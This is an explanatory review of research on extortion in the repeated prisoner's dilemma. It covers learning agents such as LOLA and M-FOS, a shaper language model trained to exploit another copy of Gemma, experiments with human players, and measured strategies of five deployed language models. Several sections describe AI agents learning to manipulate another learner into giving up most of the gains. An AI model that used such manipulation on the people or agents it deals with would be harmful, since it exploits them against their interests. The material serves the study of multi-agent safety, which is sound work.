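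In a game that may stop, X can respond only if there is another round, so w times the reciprocity must exceed c/b for cooperation to raise the learner's payoff. Reciprocity can't exceed 1, so with b = 3 and c = 1, no such strategy can meet this condition unless w is above 1/3, which is also the lower limit for exact extortion in that game.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners that all played each other, with c/b = 1/2. When every learner had the same learning rate, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat, because the slower learners stayed reciprocal long enough for the others to find cooperation worthwhile. These runs lasted 15,000 and 25,000 learning steps, and most pairs of agents will probably meet far fewer times than that.

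*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on different continuation probabilities. The experiment paired Q-learning algorithms, which keep a running estimate of how valuable each move is in each situation. The game had T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with three values of R and four discount factors. The algorithms learned to cooperate only when the discount factor was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and they cooperated more as it rose further. With low discount factors and low values of R, they never cooperated, although people in the same situation sometimes did. Neither algorithm was committed to extortion, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast a target gives in, but it suggests that such algorithms are unlikely to learn to cooperate in very short interactions.

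A learner's own learning rule can also lead to an unequal outcome. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines a rule under which players mostly repeat an action while they are content with their payoffs and choose at random when they are not. In the long run, two players who follow this rule settle on mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If one of them always cooperates instead, the other learns to defect, because its partner cooperates whatever it does.

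A player can do better by being harder to satisfy. Shah and Marden prove that changing one player's value of the parameter that controls this changes the weight of its payoff in the final outcome. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 0.5, mutual defection 0.2, and one-sided defection 0.8 to the defector and 0 to the other. By their formula, once one player's parameter is more than 5/3 times the other's, the pair settles on one-sided defection in that player's favour. The other player keeps cooperating for a payoff of 0, which is worse than it would get under any extortionate strategy. But this result holds in the limit where content players almost never experiment, and it doesn't give the number of rounds the pair needs to reach that outcome.

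## Have AI agents been extorted in experiments?

AI agents have been extorted in experiments, but so far only in simulated games. Researchers have repeatedly trained one agent to profit from the way another learns, and some of these agents learned something close to zero-determinant extortion without being given the formula. The largest gains went beyond extortion, leaving the target with less than it would have earned by always defecting. No experiment varied the chance of another round to see where extortion stops working.

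An agent can also exploit a slow learner without extorting it, by getting it to cooperate and then defecting until it stops cooperating. The learner can then average less than the mutual-defection payoff, which can't happen to a target of exact extortion.

All the prisoner's dilemma experiments below, except the one with language models, use the same payoffs, up to a constant that doesn't affect play. In terms of surplus, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. A three-to-one extortioner averages 1.29 against a target that always cooperates, and the target averages 0.43. A committed player can average at most 1.5 against a target that plays its best reply.

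### LOLA and M-FOS

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an agent called LOLA. Unlike a naive learner, LOLA adjusts its strategy to increase the payoff it would get after the other player's next learning step, so it favours changes that teach the other player to cooperate.

The players used memory-one strategies with a discount factor of 0.96, equivalent to 25 expected rounds, and the program calculated their expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, with an average surplus of 0.02. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. LOLA had a mild advantage over a naive learner, getting 0.72 to the learner's 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6, but it earned more against another LOLA agent.

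LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called M-FOS to maximize its total payoff over a series of 100 encounters, with the same discount factor. M-FOS chooses a new memory-one strategy before each encounter, and the target, a naive learner, takes one gradient step after each. M-FOS learns what works by playing many simulated series, without a model of how the target learns.

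M-FOS averaged a surplus of 1.49 against the naive learner, whose own surplus was −0.14. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then switched back and forth between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The learner kept adjusting to a strategy that M-FOS had already changed. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm instead of a policy-gradient method, its surplus was 1.26 and the learner's was 0.31, a ratio of about four to one. This time the learner did better than it would have by always defecting.

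Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next strategy and calculated a best reply. The two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under zero-determinant extortion. M-FOS's average surplus was 1.29, which is what a three-to-one extortioner would earn from full cooperation. This is the clearest case of extortion in these experiments, because the target had no lag to exploit.

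M-FOS also exploited LOLA, but only in the version that used the genetic algorithm, where M-FOS got 1.27 and LOLA got −0.09. In the policy-gradient version, both got slightly less than 1. Two M-FOS agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat with each other after a training schedule that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the researchers were surprised both when LOLA discovered tit-for-tat and when M-FOS discovered extortion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS as a case study and notes that it does not need access to an opponent's learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, M-FOS could read the strategy that the target had just used, which an agent in a real interaction would usually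 have to infer from the target's moves.

M-FOS did have to rely on observed behaviour in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Each series had 16 encounters of 16 steps. M-FOS scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.62, whereas two ordinary learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Sixteen encounters were enough for a trained agent to exploit a learner, but the learner's negative score suggests that this wasn't strict extortion.

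### Twenty encounters of ten rounds

Meulemans and colleagues studied the same question, first with calculated payoffs and then with sampled play. With calculated payoffs, an agent with a memory-one strategy learned to maximize its total payoff while a naive learner adapted to it. The agent learned to extort even when it started by always defecting.

The researchers calculated which small changes would help an agent that always defects, if it sometimes meets naive learners. Only one of its five probabilities was worth changing: p_DC, the chance of cooperating after it has defected and the other player has cooperated. Raising p_DC rewards the learner for cooperating when the agent defects, so the learner does so more often. The probabilities of cooperating on the opening move and after mutual defection stay at zero, as exact extortion requires.

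In the second step, both players were recurrent neural networks that read the history of play one round at a time. Each encounter lasted exactly ten rounds, and a series had 20 encounters. The naive learner made 20 updates, each based on 16 games played in parallel, for a total of 320 games. It began equally likely to cooperate or defect, which should have made it easier to extort than a learner that starts by defecting. The other agent updated only at the end of the series.

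This agent learned to extort the naive learner. Defection was rare in the early encounters of a series, and the agent took advantage of its partner's cooperation towards the end. In the last encounter, the agent has no later behaviour to influence, so it has the same reason to defect as a player in a known last round. A limit on the number of encounters can therefore change how an extortioner behaves, as well as limit how much the target can learn.

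For comparison, Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS learning rule. The network defected from the start of the series and earned less. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current encounter when the target learns from many games at once. A version that ignored the parallel games failed in the same way. M-FOS had succeeded in the earlier study partly because that study's program calculated payoffs exactly.

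The new method also worked in a richer game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players collect apples on a small grid. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, so each player would like the other to clean it. Players can also freeze each other for a few steps. Over 100 encounters of 64 steps, the trained agent got the naive learner to do more of the cleaning and to attack less often. The learner also earned more than it did against agents trained with the other methods. A target of extortion would benefit in this way too, but Meulemans and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent enforced a payoff ratio.

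### Two copies of a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained two copies of Google's Gemma 2 language model, each with about two billion parameters. One copy was a naive learner, and the other was a shaper, which learned to influence the first copy's learning. Their method adapts M-FOS and a simpler successor that uses a single network instead of M-FOS's two-level design, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023).

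The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each encounter lasted 20 rounds, and five encounters made up a series, which the researchers call a trial. The target updated its weights after each encounter, using five parallel games, while the shaper updated only after the whole series. In each round, both agents answered with a single token, C or D. The target's prompt gave the payoffs and the outcome of the last round. The shaper's prompt also listed how often each outcome had occurred since the start of the series, so the shaper could follow changes in the target's behaviour.

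Two naive learners trained together ended in mutual defection, and each earned 1 point a round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the target 0.10. The payoffs would be about the same if the target always cooperated and the shaper cooperated in 4% of rounds.

An exact extortioner can't earn this much. In this game, a committed player can average at most 3.67 if the target earns at least what it would get by always defecting. Here the target could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting, so cooperation wasn't its best reply. It was probably no longer trying defection often enough to learn this. The researchers measured these payoffs after training ended, so the results don't show how long the target would have kept cooperating if it had kept learning.

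During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady, which kept the target cooperating, and finally cut it almost to zero. Training lasted 200 to 300 epochs. The researchers describe setting the players' starting weights only at the beginning of training, so the target seems to have carried its learning from one series to the next. If so, the result doesn't show that five encounters are enough to make a language model give in.

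Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with different letters for the two actions, which produced targets that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In every case, the shaper averaged at least 3.95 and the target at most 0.07. The wording of the prompt mattered more. When the prompt showed the payoffs in a table, the shaper got 3.50 and the target 0.53.

They also checked whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current encounter, and both learners still ended with 1 point. But the count restarted with every encounter, and the learner that received it updated as often as its opponent. In the main experiment, the shaper remembered the whole series, updated less often than the target and had a tenth of its learning rate. The control therefore doesn't show which of these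 differences mattered. The learning rate may have, since a player that changes slowly gives its opponent more time to adapt.

The same method can also benefit the target. In one variant, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the target's payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection, but a shaper and its target learned to cooperate, with average payoffs of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the target. In another variant, the shaper's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the target defects.

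### Extortion within a single encounter

In the experiments above, the targets learned by changing their weights between encounters. Weis and colleagues showed that an agent can also extort a target whose weights stay fixed, if the target learns in context. They took a recurrent network that had learned to find a best response within one 100-round game, froze its weights, and trained a new agent against it.

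The new agent learned to extort the network. A network that looks for the best response will cooperate whenever cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting, even if its opponent keeps most of the gains. This ability lets it exploit weak opponents and cooperate with tit-for-tat, but also makes it vulnerable to extortion.

Weis and colleagues ran this experiment with two training methods. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the course of a game and chooses moves by simulating 15 rounds ahead. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The researchers couldn't tell whether the A2C agent had found a better strategy or had faced a weaker target. Its play was irregular and looked like a complicated attack on the target's particular network, while the PPI agent's play looked more like ordinary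 extortion.

The PPI agent got the larger share but earned slightly less than the payoff of 1 it would have received from steady mutual cooperation. It might have earned more by playing tit-for-tat, because the frozen network had learned to cooperate with that strategy. Only the A2C agent earned more by extorting than it could have by cooperating.

### When both agents extort

If two extortioners keep to their rules, neither gets any surplus. If they can still learn, they may end up cooperating, because each rewards the other for it.

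With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, the three-to-one strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player has cooperated and otherwise always defects. If two players using this strategy are both defecting and one cooperates once, that player loses 1 point. The other player then cooperates in the next round with probability 5/7, which gives the first player 2 points. The first player's average gain is 10/7 − 1 = 3/7 of a point, before counting any further cooperation. Both players therefore have a reason to cooperate more.

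Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Within a game, each agent's play drew the other towards cooperation, and weight updates then made this behaviour more permanent. The PPI agents settled on cooperation, while the A2C agents moved towards it at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues had earlier found the same shift from extortion to cooperation in agents that had first learned to extort naive learners.

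Agents can learn extortion without a separate stage for it. In the main experiment by Weis and colleagues, each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against random memory-one players. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. Partway through training, they tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later on.

This result depended on the agents facing varied opponents and not knowing whom they faced. When Weis and colleagues removed the memory-one players, the learning agents ended in mutual defection because they had no reason to learn to adapt to different opponents. They also ended in mutual defection when they were given information identifying their opponent. An agent with this information doesn't have to work out whom it faces, so it can defect against other learners and adapt only to memory-one players.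 The other learners then have no adaptation to influence.

Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents learned between encounters. Their agents cooperated with each other when 75% of their opponents in training were naive learners, but not when they trained only with each other. Playing against naive learners gave them a reason to reward cooperation, and playing against each other made extortion unprofitable.

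They also found that looking further ahead can make agents more extortionate. LOLA agents that anticipated only a few of the other player's learning steps learned to cooperate. Agents that anticipated 20 steps did badly against each other, because each had learned to extort a naive learner but was playing another extortioner. When the researchers fixed one of these strategies and trained a new naive learner against it, the strategy extorted the learner, which showed that the agents hadn't simply learned to defect.

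### Were these zero-determinant strategies?

A zero-determinant strategy forces the same linear relation on every opponent, so a lopsided result against one opponent doesn't show that an agent has learned such a strategy. Only two of these studies compared the learned behaviour with the theory directly, and both found a close resemblance.

Lu and colleagues used payoffs to compare M-FOS with extortion, and found that they fell near a line when M-FOS faced the best-responding target. Meulemans and colleagues compared the strategies themselves, by finding the extortion factor and value of φ that best reproduced the four learned probabilities in each of 64 training runs with calculated payoffs. The formula fitted the learned strategies well but random strategies badly.

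The researchers didn't expect an exact match. The formula applies to endless play, while their agents discounted later rounds slightly, with a factor of 0.999. The agents also maximized their payoff over the target's whole learning process, including the early encounters before it gave in. Such an agent may do better by rewarding cooperation generously at first, whereas the formula fixes a ratio from the beginning.

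M-FOS's behaviour against the naive learner doesn't meet the definition, because M-FOS kept changing its strategy between encounters. The language-model shaper doesn't meet it either, because its target ended up with less than the mutual-defection payoff. Weis and colleagues describe their agents as extortionate because the agents induced unequal cooperation, but didn't test whether the agents enforced a fixed ratio.

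### How length entered the experiments

The experiments differ widely in the number of rounds and in how the target learned.

| Experiment | Length of an encounter | Target's updates in a series | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma | discount factor of 0.96 | 100 | 10 |
| Meulemans and colleagues, sampled play | 10 rounds | 20 | 5 |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | 20 rounds | 5 | 5 |
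| Weis and colleagues | 100 rounds | none | 10 with PPI, 5 with A2C |

These figures aren't directly comparable with each other or with the hundred or more encounters that the gradient learner needed in the earlier example, because an update can be large or small and can draw on one game or many. In their calculations, Lu and colleagues also gave the target the exact slope of its payoff, so it never had to estimate the slope from noisy scores.

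None of the sampled prisoner's dilemma games ended at a random round. The studies that calculated payoffs used a discount factor instead, so their players never had an encounter stop before a repayment. The discount factors were at least 0.95, far above the threshold for exact extortion.

Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate endless play, reasoning that their small networks wouldn't distinguish the two. The language models' prompts didn't mention the number of rounds. The target received only the previous round's outcome, so it couldn't have inferred when the encounter would end.

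Only Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the same trained agents in games of different lengths. They trained the agents only on 20-round games, then tested them in games of 50 and 100 rounds. The shaper averaged 3.97 and the target 0.09, almost the same as in 20-round games. The target's behaviour couldn't depend on the number of rounds left, so a longer game mostly repeated the same pattern. The researchers didn't test shorter games, so their results don't show whether the shaper could have taught the target to cooperate in encounters of two or three rounds.

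The experiment by Weis and colleagues shows that 100 rounds can be enough for a target that learns in context to give in to extortion, but it doesn't establish the minimum number. A target needs some rounds to recognize that its opponent rewards cooperation, and the extortioner needs more rounds after that to profit from the target's cooperation.

The extortioner also needed far more experience than a single encounter provides. The PPI training procedure ran for 30 phases of 20,000 games each, and the extortioner trained against the same frozen network it exploited. Meulemans and colleagues trained their agent for 3,000 iterations, each with 128 simulated learners, or 384,000 learning histories. Each learner started from one of ten fixed sets of weights. An agent that meets an unfamiliar target only once can't prepare this way unless it can practise on a copy or something similar. It could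 instead use a ready-made zero-determinant strategy, which requires no training, but none of these experiments tested one against a neural network that learns in context.

Training the same pair of agents at several values of w would directly test how the length of the interaction affects extortion. With the payoffs that most of these studies used, exact extortion becomes impossible once w falls to 1/2. At 1/3 or below, no strategy can make a concession worthwhile (with the standard payoffs, this limit is 1/5), so a target that tries to increase its own payoff should learn to defect. The other agent could still profit while the target was learning, so the experiment would also show how much of the exploitation comes from extortion and how much from slow learning.

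## Do people and language models accept unequal terms, and does the horizon matter?

People often refuse an extortioner's terms even though refusing costs them money. In one experiment, 60 students cooperated half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. In a later experiment, people gave in more, but only when they had 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. Language models vary too much for a single answer, and studies of them rarely examine extortioners specifically. However, one can calculate how the measured strategies of five models would do against an extortioner.

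### What refusal costs, and when it can work

The learners in the last two sections changed their play only to raise their own payoff. A target with what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind can also treat the terms as an ultimatum and refuse them. At χ = 3, if the target, Y, always defects instead of always cooperating, Y gets 0.91 fewer points a round and the extortioner, X, gets 2.73 fewer.

Y gains by refusing only if X gives way soon enough. Suppose X would eventually settle for mutual cooperation, which gives both players 3 points a round. Compared with giving in, Y loses 0.91 points in each round it refuses and gains 1.09 in each round of mutual cooperation that follows. In a game of known length, Y therefore benefits from refusing if X gives way before 55% of the rounds have passed. Compared with mutual cooperation, X loses 2 points in each round of deadlock and gains only 0.73 in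 each round after Y gives in. X therefore benefits from waiting only if Y gives in within the first 27% of the rounds.

If the game ends at random, the continuation probability w determines how long Y can refuse and X can wait without a net loss. At w = 0.99, the limits are 78 rounds for Y and 30 for X. At w = 0.8, they are three rounds and one. Refusing also loses Y less at the harsher ratios that short games require.

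These figures favour Y, but only if X can respond. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner who faces such a target to watch for signs of refusal and, if they appear, perhaps lower χ, even to 1. If the target knows that X has left a fixed strategy running, it has no financial reason to refuse, though it may still dislike the unfairness or want a reputation for toughness with other partners.

In Press and Dyson's Edge discussion, Press describes a settlement that two players who both understand these strategies could also reach. Each player fixes the other's payoff at the level of mutual cooperation. If one breaks the agreement, the other lowers that player's payoff by the same amount for the same length of time.

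A target can also refuse extortion without understanding it. Shulman notes that tit-for-tat falls into mutual defection with an extortioner, which is exactly how a player who understood the ultimatum would respond. If the extortioner switches to fairer play, tit-for-tat starts cooperating again. An extortioner may not be able to tell from the moves alone whether a target is bargaining or only copying.

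### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each against a computer program, with the standard payoffs at ten cents a point. The students didn't know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, they knew only that they would interact with an opponent "for many rounds".

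Each student faced one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The strong extortioner used the three-to-one strategy from the earlier examples, with φ = 1/13, and the mild one used χ = 1.5. The generous programs used the same two factors.

Both extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 1.92 points a round and the mild one 2.08, compared with 2.37 and 2.35 for the strong and mild generous programs. Judging by their earnings, the students averaged about 1.28 against the strong extortioner, so its surplus was roughly 3.3 times theirs. That is close to the intended ratio, but both payoffs were far below the 3.73 and 1.91 that full cooperation would have produced.

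The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortioners and 68% with the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose only from 30% to 40%, a change that could have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 who faced a generous program.

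The financial incentives don't explain this difference. A student who switched from constant defection to constant cooperation would have gained 0.91 points a round against the strong extortioner but only 0.77 against the strong generous program. Lack of time to learn doesn't explain it either, because the generous programs were as complicated as the extortionate ones.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' behaviour as costly punishment. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often lowered a student's own payoff by 0.11 points a round and the strong extortioner's by 0.29, 2.6 times as much. More than half the participants said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced their decisions.

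But many of the students may have been reciprocating. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22% of the time after it defected. A player who followed only these two rates would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs. Most of the gap could come from ordinary reciprocity, since an extortioner opens with defection and never cooperates after mutual defection. This habit would protect people from extortion even if they never noticed that the terms were unfair.

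### Five hundred rounds against a known machine

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether more time or more information would change the result. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University, and each played against either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program from the earlier study. Half the students played at least 60 rounds and the other half at least 500. The students knew that after this minimum, the game had a 10% chance of ending in each round. Half were told they would face a fixed computer program, and the rest were told only that they would face a "fixed opponent".

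The table shows which program earned more in each condition.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew they faced a computer | no significant difference | the extortioner (2.94 against 2.26) |
| Students didn't know | the generous program | the generous program |

More time helped the extortioner only when the students knew they were playing a computer. In that case, their cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Among students who didn't know, cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds.

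Even in its best condition, the extortioner took a long time to do better than steady mutual cooperation, which would have earned it 3 points a round. It averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds but slightly less than 3 over the whole game. Half the extortionate programs finished above 3.

The comparison with generosity also makes extortion look better than it was. Over 500 rounds, informed students cooperated 68% of the time with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. But when a student defects, a generous strategy bears most of the loss. The payoff relations that the programs enforce imply that students averaged about 2.75 against the generous program and 1.65 against the extortioner. A program that retaliated more firmly, such as tit-for-tat, might have earned more than either, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

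The two experiments used the same payoffs in points, and the 60-round games with uninformed students gave the same result in China as in Germany, so differences between the two groups of students are unlikely to explain why extortion did better in the later study. It did better only when the games were longer and the students were informed.

The reason the information mattered is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. They found that informed students were more willing to cooperate after the program had defected. The students may also have realized that a fixed program would never offer better terms, so refusing was pointless. Researchers could separate these explanations by pairing people with a human opponent bound to a fixed strategy, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

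Game length may have affected cooperation because students in the longer games had more time to learn, or because they knew they had more rounds ahead. Human cooperation rates already differed between the long and short games in the first 60 rounds, when both groups had had equal practice. Wang and colleagues mention the prospect of future rounds as one possible reason. If so, the horizon affected people's willingness to accept unequal terms as well as how long they had to learn that cooperation paid.

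### When the extortioner is a person

A human extortioner, unlike these programs, can respond to refusal. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts just made cooperation break down.

Refusing unequal terms is less effective when the extortioner can find another partner, because the person who refuses may be replaced without getting better terms. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to have a partner replaced. Thirteen of these 29 players behaved extortionately, cooperating in 37% of rounds while their partners cooperated in 59%. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the other powerful players and 16.1 cents for the extortioners'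 partners.

An extortioner may also persist because of rewards from outside the game. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* offered some players a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Over 49 rounds, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous players did in a group without the bonus. The extortioners' partners often defected, even though this lowered their own earnings, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative because the bonus more than made up for their losses.

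### How five language models respond to the last round

The previous section described language models trained to exploit each other, but most deployed models have not been trained for a particular game. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) measured how five such models play: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. These models came out in 2024 and 2025 and now have successors.

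Most studies let models play and count how often they cooperate. Pal and colleagues instead asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, using the standard payoffs and neutral labels for the two moves. The answers gave a memory-one strategy for each model, so one can calculate how that strategy would do against opponents the model never played.

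With no instructions about goals, all five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always cooperated in the first round. Gemini did so in 41 of 50 trials. They differed mainly after a defection:

- Claude defected after its opponent had exploited it but otherwise cooperated, a strategy known as Forgiver.
- GPT-4o never cooperated again after any defection, a strategy known as Grim.
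- Gemini was close to win-stay, lose-shift but cooperated only 42% of the time after mutual defection.
- GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. After exploiting its opponent, it cooperated 54% of the time.
- Llama was the most lenient, and cooperated 26% of the time even after its opponent had exploited it.

Pal and colleagues did not include an extortioner. The table below shows calculated long-run averages for each strategy against the three-to-one extortioner (φ = 1/13) and against a player who always defects. The calculation assumes that GPT-5 always cooperates after mutual defection, as both strategies it resembles do.

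| Model | Its average against the extortioner | The extortioner's average | Its average against constant defection | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.58 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 1.89 | 0.70 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.51 | 2.54 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.61 | 2.82 | 0.57 | 2.72 |

The extortioner earns less than 3 against every model, although it could have earned 3 by cooperating. Claude's strategy, for example, cooperates with the extortioner in every second round, like the alternating target in the earlier example. In three cases, the extortioner would also have earned more by always defecting, because the models readily cooperate again after mutual defection and can therefore be exploited repeatedly.

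These figures assume that a model follows the same rule throughout the game. A deployed model can usually see the whole history and might stop forgiving an opponent that keeps defecting. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of only the last one, Claude cooperated less readily, defecting after a round of mutual cooperation if its opponent had exploited it in the round before. The table therefore shows how exposed the measured rules are, not what the models would do in a long match.

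### Do models respond to the chance of another round?

Pal and colleagues then told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, which was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% (w = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5). At w = 0.99 an extortioner can force almost any ratio exactly, but at w = 0.5 it can force none.

Only two models, Gemini and GPT-5, became consistently less cooperative as the expected game got shorter. Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its opponent and after mutual defection. GPT-4o's strategy changed, but not in a consistent direction. Claude used Forgiver and Llama used Grim at every value of w.

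This insensitivity hurts Claude more than Llama. At w = 0.5, a player who always defects would average 3.67 against Forgiver, which would get 0.33. Against Grim, the defector would average 3.00 and Grim 0.50, because Grim stops cooperating after its first loss. Forgiver is also a best reply to the turn-taking rule described earlier, so Claude could end up with the smaller share even at a horizon where no strategy can force that outcome on every opponent.

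In separate matches between the models, Pal and colleagues told them that the game would last either at least ten rounds or exactly ten. When the models knew which round was last, only GPT-5 defected in it, and none defected earlier. The other four passed up 2 extra points they could have taken without risking retaliation. Against an extortioner, cooperating in the last round would give the extortioner more than its intended ratio.

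Another study found different behavior near a known end. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length. In most conditions, the models defected more in the last two rounds than before. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so a model's response to a known end seems to depend on the setting as well as on the model.

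### Payoffs, language and instructions

Huynh and colleagues set out mainly to test the effect of stakes. They multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the incentives unchanged. An extortioner's options also stay the same, because the possible ratios and the threshold for w depend only on the relative sizes of the payoffs. A target that only maximized its payoff would play the same way at all three scales.

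The models cooperated more at the two higher stakes than at the lowest. Claude's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral's barely changed. The effect of the stakes also depended on the language of the prompt, and was largest in French among the five languages tested. The same model can therefore play differently in games that are strategically identical. The results don't show whether higher stakes would make a model accept unequal terms, because the games paired language models with each other and the prompts gave some of them cooperative or selfish personalities.

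Pal and colleagues changed the relative payoffs instead. The payoff for mutual cooperation was always 10, but the cost of cooperating, x, ranged from 0 to 10. This is a form of the donation game, in which exact extortion requires w to be above x/10. Most models became less cooperative as x rose, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting at the highest costs. Claude kept to Forgiver until cooperation had no joint benefit. A higher cost therefore means that an extortioner needs a longer game and that most models are less willing to cooperate.

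A one-sentence instruction had a larger effect. When Pal and colleagues asked the models to maximize their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time, Llama used Grim, and GPT-5 used a randomized form of win-stay, lose-shift. When the instruction was "Be a saint", four of the five always cooperated. So the operator's prompt can determine whether the same model is easy or impossible to extort.

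### Tournaments against classical strategies

In a tournament, a model faces many opponents and can't assume they will cooperate. The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, by Payne and Alloui-Cros, included ten classical strategies and models from OpenAI and Google. After each phase, the more successful players became more numerous. The models had instructions to maximize their total score and knew the chance of the game ending after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. The most recent models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one tournament also included Claude 3 Haiku.

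Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even in hostile conditions, and in one tournament they died out. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after being exploited. Payne and Alloui-Cros also analysed almost 32,000 explanations the models gave for their moves. The models often mentioned the likely length of the game and tried to guess the opponent's strategy, and the researchers argue that this reasoning influenced the moves. Such reasoning would help a target of extortion, since the value of a concession depends on both the game's length and the opponent's strategy.

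No strategy in this tournament was designed to enforce an extortionate ratio. The closest was suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. If the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round and no limit on the number of rounds, this strategy would average 3.2 points per round against a player who always cooperates, and that player would average 2.7. This is mild compared with a three-to-one split, so doing well against such an opponent is weak evidence of how a model would respond to harsher terms.

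In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) ran a larger tournament in which language models played against 240 classical strategies. The games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did about as well as the best classical strategies and tended to cooperate until provoked. The 240 strategies probably include some extortioners, but the main results combine many kinds of opponents, so they don't show how the models did against extortion.

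Singh and colleagues also compared how quickly models and people adapted when an opponent changed its strategy. In their table, the models recover in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but they describe the models as slower in the introduction. Only ten people took part. Some of the payoffs also look too high. A player who cooperates in 81% of rounds can average at most 3.37 with the standard payoffs, but the table gives 4.25. Unless the two figures cover different rounds, at least one must be wrong.

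### Which models are most exposed?

An agent that always cooperates faces a greater danger than extortion, because an opponent that recognizes this strategy has no reason to offer the agent anything and can defect in every round.

A strict retaliator is much safer from extortion. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 in ten-round games against an agent that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. An exact extortioner that opened by defecting against such a player would earn little more than the mutual-defection payoff. But the retaliator would also lose the gains from cooperating with a partner who had defected once by mistake. GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, so an extortioner that can send messages might try claiming that it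 defected by accident.

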